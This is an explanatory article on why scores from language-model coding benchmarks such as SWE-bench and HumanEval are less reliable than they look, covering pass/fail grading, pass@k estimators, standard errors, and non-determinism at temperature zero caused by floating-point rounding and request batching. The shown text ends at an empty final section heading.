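# Threats to validity in comparing language models on software engineering tasks: non-determinism at temperature zero, few repeated runs, hand-made gold answers and pass/fail scoring

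## What a score on a coding benchmark measures

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with an automatic procedure for grading the answers. Companies and researchers run language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, on these benchmarks and publish the share of tasks that each model solves. They report these percentages on leaderboards and in release announcements, and a lead of two or three points often counts as progress. Whether such a lead shows progress depends on how the scores were produced. A "threat to validity" is any reason why a conclusion might not follow from a measurement, and coding benchmarks have several. The same model can give different answers to the same request under the same settings, which is called non-determinism, yet most evaluators try each task only once. People write the reference answers and the tests used for grading, and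 can make mistakes in both. Answers are also graded only as pass or fail, with no partial credit.

Around 2021, most researchers still graded a generated program by how closely its text matched a reference solution. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued against this in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Any program has a huge number of equivalents that share little of its wording, and the similarity scores of correct and incorrect programs from their own model, Codex, overlapped a good deal. They graded with unit tests instead, short pieces of code that call the program and check the result. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each.

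A HumanEval problem asks for one short function. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) also uses tests to score answers, but its tasks are 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. In 2024, OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of these tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests, then chose 500 of the tasks that passed (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Scores on this subset, SWE-bench Verified, became standard in announcements of new models.

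### One task from bug report to verdict

Astropy is a Python library for astronomers. A user reported that its reader for QDP files, a plain-text table format, accepted commands only in capital letters, although QDP ignores case. A file with the line `read serr 1 2` crashed the reader with the message "Unrecognized QDP line". In the SWE-bench task astropy-14365, a model receives this report and the project's code from before the repair. It has to return a patch, a file that lists the lines to remove and add, without seeing the tests that check it.

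Astropy's developers had already fixed the bug in a pull request, a set of changes that a contributor submits for review. Jimenez and colleagues used its changes to the program as the gold patch, the reference answer for the task, and took the tests from its changes to the test files. The gold patch alters two lines. One change makes the pattern matcher ignore case, and the other makes the file reader recognise the missing-value marker "NO" in lower case as well.

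Jimenez and colleagues then ran the tests once without the gold patch and once with it. One test failed without the patch and passed with it. This fail-to-pass test checks that the bug is fixed. Eight others passed both times. These pass-to-pass tests, or regression tests, check that a repair hasn't broken anything else. A typical SWE-bench task has one fail-to-pass test and about 51 regression tests.

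To grade a task, a program resets the project to its state before the repair, installs it, adds the tests, applies the model's patch and runs the tests. If the patch does not apply, the program tries to fix its formatting, and if it still does not apply, the task scores zero. The model has solved the task only if every fail-to-pass test and every regression test passes, and a test that never ran counts as a failure.

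Claude 2, a model Anthropic released in 2023, found the right place in the Astropy code but changed the pattern `READ [TS]ERR` to `read [ts]err`. The reader would now accept commands in lower case and reject the capitals that worked before. The fail-to-pass test failed, as did existing tests, so the task was scored as not solved.

Claude 2 passed a task from the plotting library Matplotlib with a patch that looked quite different from the developers' gold patch. A user wanted two settings to accept 1 and 0 in place of True and False. Claude 2 added explicit checks for the two numbers, while the developers rewrote the condition to cover any value other than text and deleted an old warning. Claude 2's patch counted as a solution because it passed the one fail-to-pass test and all 39 regression tests. The grader never compares a model's patch with the gold patch, but the gold patch determined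 which tests count. Audits have found many flaws in those tests, and any flaw affects every model's grade.

The all-or-nothing rule also discards information. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 the files that needed editing, it produced 1,078 patches that applied cleanly, of which 110 solved their task. Another 26 passed every fail-to-pass test but broke something else, and 15 repaired part of the problem without breaking anything. Those 41 patches scored zero, as did the 471 that changed no test result.

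### One attempt and several

The main score reported is usually pass@1, the probability that a single attempt solves a task, averaged over the tasks. Evaluators mostly estimate it from one run, which is one attempt at every task under fixed settings. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, describe this as standard practice in papers, model releases and leaderboards. But one run gives only a pass or fail for each task, which is a crude estimate of the probability of solving it.

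If a model solves a task in c of m runs, then c/m estimates its chance of solving that task in one attempt. The same counts can be used to estimate pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that all k succeed. Pass@k suits programmers who can test several candidates and keep one that works. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k in *τ-bench* for customer-service agents, which are of little use if they handle a refund correctly on some days and not on others.

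Write C(m, k) for the number of ways to pick k runs out of m. For one task the estimates are:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

The benchmark's figure is the average of these values over all tasks, and for k = 1 both formulas reduce to c/m.

If a model solves a task in 6 of 10 runs, pass@1 is 0.6. The ten runs form 45 pairs. Both runs succeed in 15 of them, both fail in 6, and exactly one succeeds in 24. So pass@2 is 1 − 6/45 = 0.87, and pass^2 is 15/45 = 0.33. Computing pass@2 as 1 − (1 − 0.6)² instead gives 0.84. Chen and colleagues showed that this shortcut gives results that are too low on average, because it uses 0.6 as the model's exact success rate when ten runs only estimate that rate.

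Two models with the same pass@1 can differ widely in how consistently they solve tasks. If one model always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest, while another has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt, both have a pass@1 of 50%. The first model's pass@2 and pass^2 are also 50%, but the second has a pass@2 of 75% and a pass^2 of 25%. Real systems fall between these extremes. Bjarnason and colleagues ran Devstral-2, a coding model from the French company Mistral, in a small scaffold (the program that gives a model its tools, runs its commands and returns the results). On SWE-bench Verified, its pass@1 was 63.5%, its pass@5 was 76.2% and its pass^5 was 49.1%.

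### Temperature and greedy decoding

A model can solve a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday because of the way it writes. It produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i, the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature. The software then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. The lower the temperature, the more probability goes to the highest-scoring tokens. If there are only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and more than 99% at 0.2.

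The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so software treats that setting as a special case and takes the token with the highest score. This is called greedy decoding. In principle, the same request always produces the same output, because identical text leads to identical scores and therefore the same next token at every step. Outputs still vary in practice, and Bjarnason and colleagues name rounding in floating-point arithmetic and the grouping of requests into batches among the reasons. Jimenez and colleagues decoded greedily and generated a single patch per task, partly because generation was expensive, so a second run might have given different results.

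Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises evaluators not to lower the temperature just to get steadier scores, because doing so changes what they measure. If a model answers a true/false question correctly 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, it will answer correctly every time with greedy decoding (temperature zero). If it is correct only 40% of the time, greedy decoding will make it wrong every time. These changes may not cancel out across questions. In one of Miller's examples, where the probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly between one third and one, greedy decoding raises the expected score from 67% to 75% with no change in the model.

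### The standard error and the two targets

The standard error is the usual measure of the typical distance between a score and the value it estimates. For a proportion p measured on n tasks, Miller gives it as √(p(1 − p)/n). If a model solves 75% of 500 tasks, its score has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25/500), or about 1.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from roughly 71% to 79%. On HumanEval's 164 problems, the same score would have a standard error of 3.4 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

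The formula assumes that the tasks are independent random draws from a large population of similar ones. How well that assumption fits depends on which of two quantities the score is meant to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions.

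The uncertainty in a score depends on whether it is used to estimate benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy treats the tasks as fixed, so its only random error is run noise, which arises because a model may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. Evaluators can make this noise as small as they like by repeating the runs. Generalized accuracy also carries task-sampling noise, because the benchmark could have contained other tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that an evaluator who knew a model's exact success probability on every benchmark task would still be unsure about tasks outside the benchmark. The 1.9 points include both kinds of noise, so they fit generalized accuracy but overstate the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy. According to NIST's *New Report*, a web summary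 of the publication, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Calling one model the better programmer is a claim about its accuracy on programming tasks in general. SWE-bench gives only limited support for such a claim because its tasks are not a random sample. Jimenez and colleagues started from about 90,000 pull requests and kept those that had been merged, resolved a reported issue and came with usable tests. Of the resulting 2,294 tasks, 850 come from the web framework Django. Tasks from one project may well resemble each other, so a standard error that treats them as independent may be too small. Miller found that on reading tests with several questions per passage, the true standard error could be three times what this simple formula gives.

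### Random error, systematic error and four kinds of validity

Run noise and task-sampling noise are random errors, which are as likely to raise a score as to lower it and shrink when averaged over more runs or more tasks. A systematic error shifts the score in the same direction every time. If the tests for 25 of 500 tasks rejected every correct repair, no model that repaired those bugs properly could score above 95%, however many times evaluators ran it. Milletarì and Kundu note that more attempts also cannot "correct an unrepresentative task mix". Some systematic errors affect all models alike and leave their order intact, so the troublesome ones are those that favour one model over another.

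Software engineering researchers commonly sort such problems into four kinds of validity, a scheme that goes back to the social sciences.

Conclusion validity concerns whether the results support the claimed difference or chance could have produced it. Suppose a new version of an agent scores 33% in one run and the old version scored 31%. Bjarnason and colleagues repeated runs of unchanged agents and found gaps of 2.2 to 6.0 points between the best and worst runs, so chance alone could explain this gain. Extra runs help with this kind of validity but not with the other three.

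A comparison has internal validity if the difference comes only from the thing being compared. A difference between models' scores can also come from their scaffolds. OpenAI noted that on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of 300 tasks, GPT-4 solved 2.7% with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one called CodeR. When two companies test their models in different scaffolds, a gap of a few points may have little to do with the models. Exposure to the tasks during training can also cause a difference. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 reproduced a gold patch from a short hint about the bug, and that models from Anthropic and Google also reproduced details of tasks. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified.

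Construct validity concerns whether a score captures the quality that people take it to measure. People take a SWE-bench score to measure the ability to fix bugs, but the grader records whether certain tests pass, and those tests can reject a correct repair. Jimenez and colleagues also caution that generated code can pass its tests and still be less efficient or less readable than what a person would have written.

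External validity is the extent to which a result holds outside the setting that produced it. Every SWE-bench task comes from a popular, well-maintained open-source Python project with good tests. A bank that maintains thirty-year-old code in another language, with few tests and no public discussion of its bugs, has to guess how well a model that scores 75% on SWE-bench would do on its own code.

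## Case: asking ChatGPT for the same program several times

One way to measure non-determinism is to send a model the same programming problem several times and compare the programs it returns. Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, and also counted how many other researchers had accounted for non-determinism. They presented the journal version at FSE, a software engineering conference, in June 2025, and papers on generated code still cite it. OpenAI has since replaced both models, so the percentages below are weak evidence of how much a current model varies.

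The study used 165 problems from CodeContests, 500 from APPS and 164 from HumanEval, for a total of 829. CodeContests and APPS collect problems from programming-contest and practice websites, while HumanEval consists of short functions. For each problem, the researchers sent the same prompt in five separate requests, containing the problem description and an instruction to write Python code. They ran the five programs on the benchmark's tests, with a time limit of three seconds, and recorded every output and whether it was correct.

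They then compared the programs by behaviour, wording and structure:

- Semantic similarity concerns what the programs do. Its main measure, the output equivalence rate, is the share of a problem's tests on which all five programs produce the same output, correct or not. The study also compared test pass rates, the share of tests that each program passes.
- Syntactic similarity concerns wording: how many words two programs share in the same order, as a fraction of one program's length, and how many words one would have to change to turn one program into the other.
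- Structural similarity compares syntax trees, which show how a program's functions, loops and conditions nest inside one another.

At ChatGPT's default temperature of 1, the output equivalence rate was zero for about half of the APPS and HumanEval problems and for three quarters of the CodeContests problems.

| Benchmark | No test on which all five outputs agreed, temperature 1 | The same, temperature 0 | One program passed every test and another passed none, temperature 1 |
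|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 75.76% | 43.64% | 3.64% |
| APPS | 51.00% | 27.40% | 10.40% |
| HumanEval | 47.56% | 18.29% | 39.63% |

A single program that crashes is enough to produce a rate of zero when the other four run normally, so a zero does not mean that all five programs behaved differently. On HumanEval, pairs of programs for the same problem still gave the same output on an average of 67% of the tests.

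Different outputs don't always mean different grades either. GPT-3.5's CodeContests programs passed only 16% of the tests on average. Five programs that are wrong in five different ways have an output equivalence rate of zero, but a pass/fail grader fails them all. Only six CodeContests problems had one program that passed every test and another that passed none. On HumanEval, 65 of the 164 problems did, even though the programs for that benchmark were the most alike in wording, structure and output. These counts are minimums for changed pass/fail verdicts, because a program that fails even one test fails the task.

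A pass/fail result can change between runs only on problems that the model sometimes solves. If p is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, the variance of the result is p(1 − p), which is zero for problems the model always or never solves and largest at p = 0.5. The variation between runs therefore depends on how hard the benchmark is for the model, as well as on the model itself.

Much of this noise averages out over a whole benchmark. On HumanEval, the variance of the test pass rate across the five requests averaged 0.09. If the problems vary independently, the standard error is √(0.09/164), or about 2.3 percentage points, for the average pass rate from one run, and about 3.3 points for the difference between two such runs. A benchmark total can therefore look fairly steady even when two fifths of its problems swing between extremes, but it is still too noisy to separate two models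 that are three points apart.

### Temperature zero

Ouyang and colleagues found that setting ChatGPT's temperature to zero reduced the variation but much of it remained, although many researchers had believed this setting made the model deterministic. On CodeContests, the shared wording rose from 0.22 to 0.61 on a scale where 1 means identical text. The number of problems for which one program passed every test and another passed none fell from six to three. The average test pass rate changed little, from 16% to 15%. GPT-4 was only slightly more consistent at the lower temperature. The share of CodeContests problems with no test on which all five programs agreed was 46.06% at temperature 1 and 41.21% at zero.

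In one of their experiments, ChatGPT's API returned five answers to a single request at temperature zero, and those answers had a wording similarity of 1.00. Five answers from separate requests had a similarity of 0.61. This suggests that the remaining variation comes from something that differs between requests, though at the time researchers could only guess at causes such as rounding errors.

The prompt mattered too. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to set out its reasoning step by step before writing the code, the wording similarity at temperature zero dropped from 0.61 to 0.38. By contrast, Sawadogo, Sabane and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Non-Determinism of Code Generation*, found far fewer inconsistent problems than the original study, with a smaller improvement on HumanEval. They gave GPT-3.5 the same 829 problems, again five times each, with a prompt that told it to analyse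 the problem, plan the steps and then write the program. But they also raised the time limit from three seconds to nine, so the improvement can't be credited to the prompt alone, because programs that would have timed out in the original experiment may have finished in theirs.

### Different text, same verdict

A newer model's programs also varied in text without any effect on the grade. Jacopin (2026), in *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*, asked twelve models to write a priority queue, a data structure that returns its most urgent item first. He set the temperature to zero and repeated most requests 50 times. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced between 6 and 11 distinct programs per experiment, all of them correct. In one set of ten runs in the programming language Rust, it wrote six programs that differed in variable names, comments and the order of the code. All six compiled and passed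 their tests, so pass/fail scoring alone would have missed the variation.

The same paper's results for Mistral Medium show that such variation isn't always harmless. In Python, the model wrote 50 different programs in 50 runs, all correct. In Rust, it also wrote 50 different programs, but 19 didn't compile. The other 31 compiled and passed their tests. An evaluator therefore can't use the number of distinct programs to predict how much a score will vary. Jacopin's main experiments cover a single task, so they can't show how often pass/fail verdicts change across a benchmark.

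*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) also supports measuring consistency between runs by meaning rather than surface form. Comparisons of benchmark scores call for a narrower measure, which is how often the verdict on a task changes between runs. Differences in the text can still matter for qualities that the tests don't check, such as security. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026), a study of security flaws in generated C++ code, collected three independent solutions per model and task because a flaw in a single program could be typical of the model or specific to that attempt.

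### How papers handle the threat

Ouyang and colleagues found that most papers in their own field ignored non-determinism. They searched Google Scholar for work on code generation with language models from January 2022 to July 2023 and kept the 76 papers that reported experiments. Sixteen of these (21.1%) took non-determinism into account in their experiments, another 11 only discussed it, and 49 did not mention it. The 21.1% is a generous count because it includes papers that only fixed the random seed, the number that starts off a model's random choices. At best, a fixed seed makes one run repeatable, but it doesn't show how different the result would have been with another seed.

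Several later papers raise the problem under "threats to validity", the section where software engineering researchers list reasons to doubt their own results. Some of the remedies in these papers address much more of the problem than others.

The most popular way to reduce variation between runs is to set the temperature to zero. *A Methodological Framework for LLM-Based Mining of Software Repositories* (2025) describes this as almost universal among researchers who use language models to study software projects and want repeatable output. It removes the deliberate randomness in choosing tokens, but a single run at temperature zero does not show how much variation remains, and, as Miller warned, the setting changes what the score measures. Other settings matter too. In *Studying How Configurations Impact Code Generation in LLMs*, Donato (2025) tested ChatGPT on 548 Java methods and found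 that temperature had only a marginal effect compared with top-p, a setting that limits the choice to the most probable tokens.

Some researchers combine a low temperature with a few repeats. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SHERPA*, tested a method that leads a model through a fixed sequence of steps, such as writing tests before code. They used a temperature of 0.01 and averaged three runs. Averaging three independent runs cuts the standard error from run noise to 58% of its size in a single run, but their results table lists only the averages. On HumanEval, the method lowered GPT-4o's score by 1.0 percentage points and raised the score of the coding model Qwen2.5 Coder by 1.4 points, a change of about two problems in each case. The spread of the three runs would have given readers at least a rough idea of whether such small differences exceeded run noise.

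*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model writes better TypeScript when software blocks every token that would break the language's typing rules. Six models attempted 159 HumanEval problems with and without this restriction, at three temperatures and with ten seeds each, producing about 57,000 programs. The researchers applied the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired differences lean to one side more than chance would explain, and also reported effect sizes. The unrestricted models solved more problems in all 18 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 16. The other two differences, of 1.9 and 1.4 points, were not significant, but with only one run per setting they would have looked like wins for the unrestricted models too.

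Ten runs with a statistical test deal well with variation between runs, but not with the choice of problems or mistakes in the test cases. Biagiola and colleagues partly addressed the choice of problems by repeating the comparison on a second benchmark with two of the models.

Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings*, asked ten models to predict what pieces of code would do, such as the output for a given input. They argue that running the experiment only once does not threaten validity. They write that repeating it k times would let them count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded, but that people do not in practice ask a model repeatedly and pick out the correct answer.

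This is a good reason not to report pass@k, but it doesn't justify running the experiment only once, because repeated runs also give a more precise pass@1, the figure relevant to someone who asks only once. Repeated runs matter less for Liu and colleagues' main finding, that models do far worse on complex code than on simple code. On questions about loops, for instance, the average score fell from 41.1% to 20.2%, and run noise is very unlikely to explain a drop that large across ten models. The ranking of individual models is less certain. On the same questions, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 37.0% and GPT-5-mini 35.5%, a difference of three problems out of 200.

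*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends that researchers repeat their experiments, report the spread of the results and justify the number of repeats, for example by adding runs until the averages settle. Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, writes that many researchers and practitioners still report a single output, a bare average, the best of several attempts or pass@k. Ortin asks them to report separately how well a system performs, how much its results vary and how precisely the experiment has measured both, which is the only one of the three that more runs improve.

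### Models without a temperature setting

Some models do not offer temperature zero. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature, so the researchers ran their whole experiment three times instead. In each run, GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 software requirements, and about 96% of the test cases were valid. The researchers concluded that non-determinism had no significant effect on overall performance. But as with ChatGPT on HumanEval, individual results varied more than the total. The number of valid test cases stayed the same in all three runs for only 33 of the 43 requirements.

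A temperature setting can also have no effect. *GPT-4.1 Sets the Standard in Automated Experiment Design Using Novel Python Libraries* (2025) reports that the online service for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, ignored the temperature that users requested. Researchers could therefore truthfully report that they had requested temperature zero when the model had run at another value. They would have to repeat the same request to find out how much the answers varied.

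## Case: one thousand identical requests at temperature zero

Ouyang and colleagues could only guess why ChatGPT's answers varied at temperature zero, because they had no access to the computers that ran it. Researchers who run a model on their own machines can look for the cause. Horace He did this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025. He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a large Alibaba model that anyone can download. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long.

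The model produced 80 different texts from the 1,000 requests, although greedy decoding should have produced one. The most common text appeared 78 times, so two answers picked at random would match less than 8% of the time. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, which ended just before Feynman's place of birth. At the 103rd token, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Those 8 answers account for at most 8 of the 80 texts, so the other 992 must have diverged later into at least 72 texts.

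Queens is part of New York City, so both versions are true and a grader would accept either. The experiment used one prompt and nobody graded the answers, so it can't show how much a benchmark score would change. It does identify the cause of the variation. When the lab replaced the parts of the software it suspected, all 1,000 answers were identical.

### Rounding makes the order of addition matter

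Computers store fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of leading digits and round off the rest. Because of this rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. Thinking Machines Lab illustrates this with a format that keeps three digits. It can hold 1230 and 23.4 exactly, but their sum, 1253.4, rounds to 1250. Adding another 23.4 gives 1273.4, which rounds to 1270. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 46.8, and adding 1230 gives 1276.8, which rounds to 1280.

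Language models commonly use BF16, a 16-bit number format with slightly more than two decimal digits of precision. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the order of adding 1, 0.0016 and 0.0027 changes the result. The next number above 1 that BF16 can hold is about 1.0078, so adding 0.0016 to 1 gives 1, and then adding 0.0027 gives 1 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just over half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so adding that sum to 1 gives 1.0078. In FP32, a 32-bit format with much smaller gaps, both orders give the same result for these numbers, though not for all numbers.

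Even a short sum can give many different totals when the order of addition changes. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers that add up to exactly zero, shuffled them 10,000 times and got 102 different totals. A language model adds up long lists of numbers many times for every token it writes. If it always added them in the same order, the rounding errors would be the same every time and would not affect repeatability. However, the order can change between two identical requests.

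### Other users' requests change the order

A server that runs a language model usually computes the next token for several waiting requests together, as a batch, because this makes better use of the graphics processor (GPU). The batch size depends on how many people are using the service at that moment.

The other requests in a batch affect a user's answer, although mathematically they should make no difference. This happens because of how engineers write kernels, the small programs that each carry out one operation on the GPU. A GPU has many cores that work in parallel. When the batch is large, a kernel can give each core complete sums to work out, and the core adds the terms from first to last. When the batch is small, this would leave many cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among different cores and then adds the subtotals. This is faster but changes the order of addition.

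Three operations in a language model involve sums of this kind:

- Normalisation rescales the list of numbers that represents a token. To do so, it needs the average of their squares, which is a sum over the whole list.
- Matrix multiplication computes a table in which every entry is a sum of products. Kernels divide the table into tiles and give each tile to one core. A table of 1,024 by 1,024 entries has only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, too few to keep a GPU busy, so a kernel may divide the sums as well. For very small batches, it may also switch to other hardware instructions, which add in an order of their own.
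- Attention combines information from all the earlier tokens in a text. While a model is writing, each request has only one new token to process, so the kernel often has to divide the earlier tokens among the cores. With 1,000 earlier tokens and four cores, each core gets 250. With a different number of cores, the pieces and the rounding change. The order can also depend on whether the server reads a long prompt in one go or in parts.

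The server is still deterministic in the sense that the same set of requests, processed together in the same way, would produce the same answers. But users control only their own requests, and everyone else's traffic is effectively random to them. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the problem affects servers with other kinds of processor as well as those with GPUs.

This explanation fits what Ouyang and colleagues saw in 2023, when ChatGPT's answers matched within a single request but not across separate requests. OpenAI's servers probably computed the answers to a single request in the same batch and the answers to separate requests in different batches.

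### Why random thread order is the wrong explanation

A more common explanation is that a GPU runs thousands of threads at once and adds up their results in the order they finish, which is unpredictable. Yuan and colleagues give this explanation, and Thinking Machines Lab quotes and disputes it.

Some kernels do work like this. They use an atomic add, an operation in which each core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes. Running the same kernel twice on the same input can then give different totals. But the forward pass, the calculation that turns the text so far into scores for the next token, usually contains no atomic adds. Either there are enough separate sums to give each core its own, or the kernel combines the subtotals in a fixed order, which slows it down very little.

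Thinking Machines Lab tested the claim by multiplying the same two matrices of BF16 numbers 1,000 times on a GPU. The calculation ran in parallel and involved rounding, yet every result matched the first bit for bit. When the lab multiplied one row on its own and then as part of a larger matrix, the two results for that row differed in the same way every time.

If random thread order caused the variation, evaluators would see it even when sending one request at a time to their own machine. If the batch is the cause, they can avoid the variation by controlling the batch. *LLM-42*, a paper on deterministic serving, describes switching off variable batches as a simple way to remove non-determinism, but says it severely reduces the number of requests a server can handle.

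### From a rounding error to a different answer

Most rounding differences have no effect on the text, because with greedy decoding a small change in the scores matters only when the top two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show a case where the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one answer. In another answer to the same question, with the same text up to that point, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The two answers therefore continued with different words, and since each token depends on the text before it, every later token was based on different text.

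In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how often probabilities move like this. They ran four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on four types of GPU, in batches of 2 to 16 requests. Each batch contained one test question and other questions picked at random, and they ran each configuration 50 times. They recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step until the outputs first differed. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. Almost all the large shifts were in probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9.

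The softmax formula explains this pattern. When only two tokens have a realistic chance, the probability p of the first depends on the difference between their scores, and a small change d in that difference changes p by about p(1 − p) × d. With d = 0.1, a probability of 50% moves by 2.5 percentage points, while one of 99% moves by 0.1. Fu and colleagues found that the scores shifted by similar amounts for likely and unlikely tokens.

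They also found nearly the same variation in all four models, on all four types of GPU, and in versions of Google's Gemma 3 from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. If one model's benchmark score varies more than another's, it is probably because its most likely tokens are nearly tied more often or because it writes longer answers. If each token had a one in a thousand chance of a flip, a 100-token function would come out differently about 10% of the time, a 1,000-token program 63% of the time, and a 10,000-token chain of reasoning almost always. This may be why the wording of GPT-3.5's programs varied more when Ouyang and colleagues asked it to reason step by step first.

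### How far benchmark scores move

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on scores. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They ran every model on the same tests with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, which varied the type of GPU (Nvidia's L40S or A100), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32 requests). The tests included AIME 2024 (30 competition mathematics problems) and the easy part of LiveCodeBench (a collection of programming problems). The table gives the standard deviation of each model's score across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points.

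| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | LiveCodeBench-Easy, BF16 | LiveCodeBench-Easy, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.67 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 2.31 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.79 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The paper's abstract describes the largest figure as "up to 9% variation in accuracy", which understates the spread. For 12 scores to have a standard deviation of 9.15 points, the best and worst must be at least 17 points apart. However, each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so a handful of changed answers can produce a gap of this size.

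The programming results vary less, but the variation is as large as many of the leads that companies advertise. If a model's score has a standard deviation of 2.31 points, two scores from different set-ups typically differ by about 3.3 points (2.31 × √2). An evaluator who tested the same model at temperature zero on two servers could easily mistake it for two models of different quality.

The text varied far more than the scores. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the first model in the table gave different answers across the set-ups on more than 90% of the problems in BF16, yet its score had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points. In FP32, its answers differed on 2.2% of the problems. Answer length also varied. On LiveCodeBench-Easy, the number of tokens written for the same problem had an average standard deviation of around 5,000 for the two reasoning models, compared with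 8 and 31 for the other two models. Part of that contrast comes from the researchers' token limits, which were 32,768 for reasoning models and 2,048 for the others.

These models are small by current standards, and Yuan and colleagues did not run large-scale experiments on models above 70 billion parameters. They found that token probabilities varied less with larger batches, whereas Fu and colleagues found that they varied more. The two groups used different batch sizes and numbers of GPUs, so neither result is a sound basis for choosing a batch size.

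The set-ups still gave different results at a temperature of 0.7. The first model's average AIME score over 16 runs in BF16 had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six set-ups. With 64 runs it was 0.4. Yuan and colleagues attribute most of this variation to limited precision, but ordinary sampling could produce it too. If p is the chance of solving a problem and p(1 − p) averages 0.1, sampling alone should give a standard deviation of √(0.1/(30 × 16)), or 1.4 points, for 16 runs and 0.7 points for 64. The FP32 results, 1.2 and 0.7 points, are close to these values. Rounding probably stops a fixed seed from repeating the same random choices but adds little to the noise they cause.

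### Fixing the order of addition

The two ways to make greedy decoding more repeatable are to make the rounding errors smaller and to make them the same every time.

Yuan and colleagues take the first approach. Running entirely in FP32 takes about twice as much memory and time as BF16, so they developed LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each multiplication. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers differed between set-ups. Near-ties can still flip, but only when they are much closer.

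Thinking Machines Lab takes the second approach with batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the size of the batch. For matrix multiplication, the kernel divides the work the same way for all batch sizes, which makes it about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library. For attention, the kernel splits the earlier tokens into pieces of a fixed size rather than a fixed number of pieces, so 1,000 tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

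To measure the overall slowdown, the lab had a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, write 1,000 texts of about 100 tokens each on one GPU. The standard software took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42, still 62% longer than the standard software. The developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, soon reduced the slowdown, reporting an average of 34% in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). *LLM-42* objects that batch-invariant kernels slow down every request, including those from users who don't need repeatable answers, and proposes scheduling the work differently to get the same result.

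Batch-invariant kernels guarantee identical results only on the same type of GPU. A different type may add numbers in a different order even if the batch is the same. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents ReproFuse, a system meant to remove this limit by using only arithmetic operations that an international standard defines exactly. Until such a system is widely used, a research group with different hardware may be unable to reproduce another group's greedy run exactly.

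### What evaluators can use in late 2026

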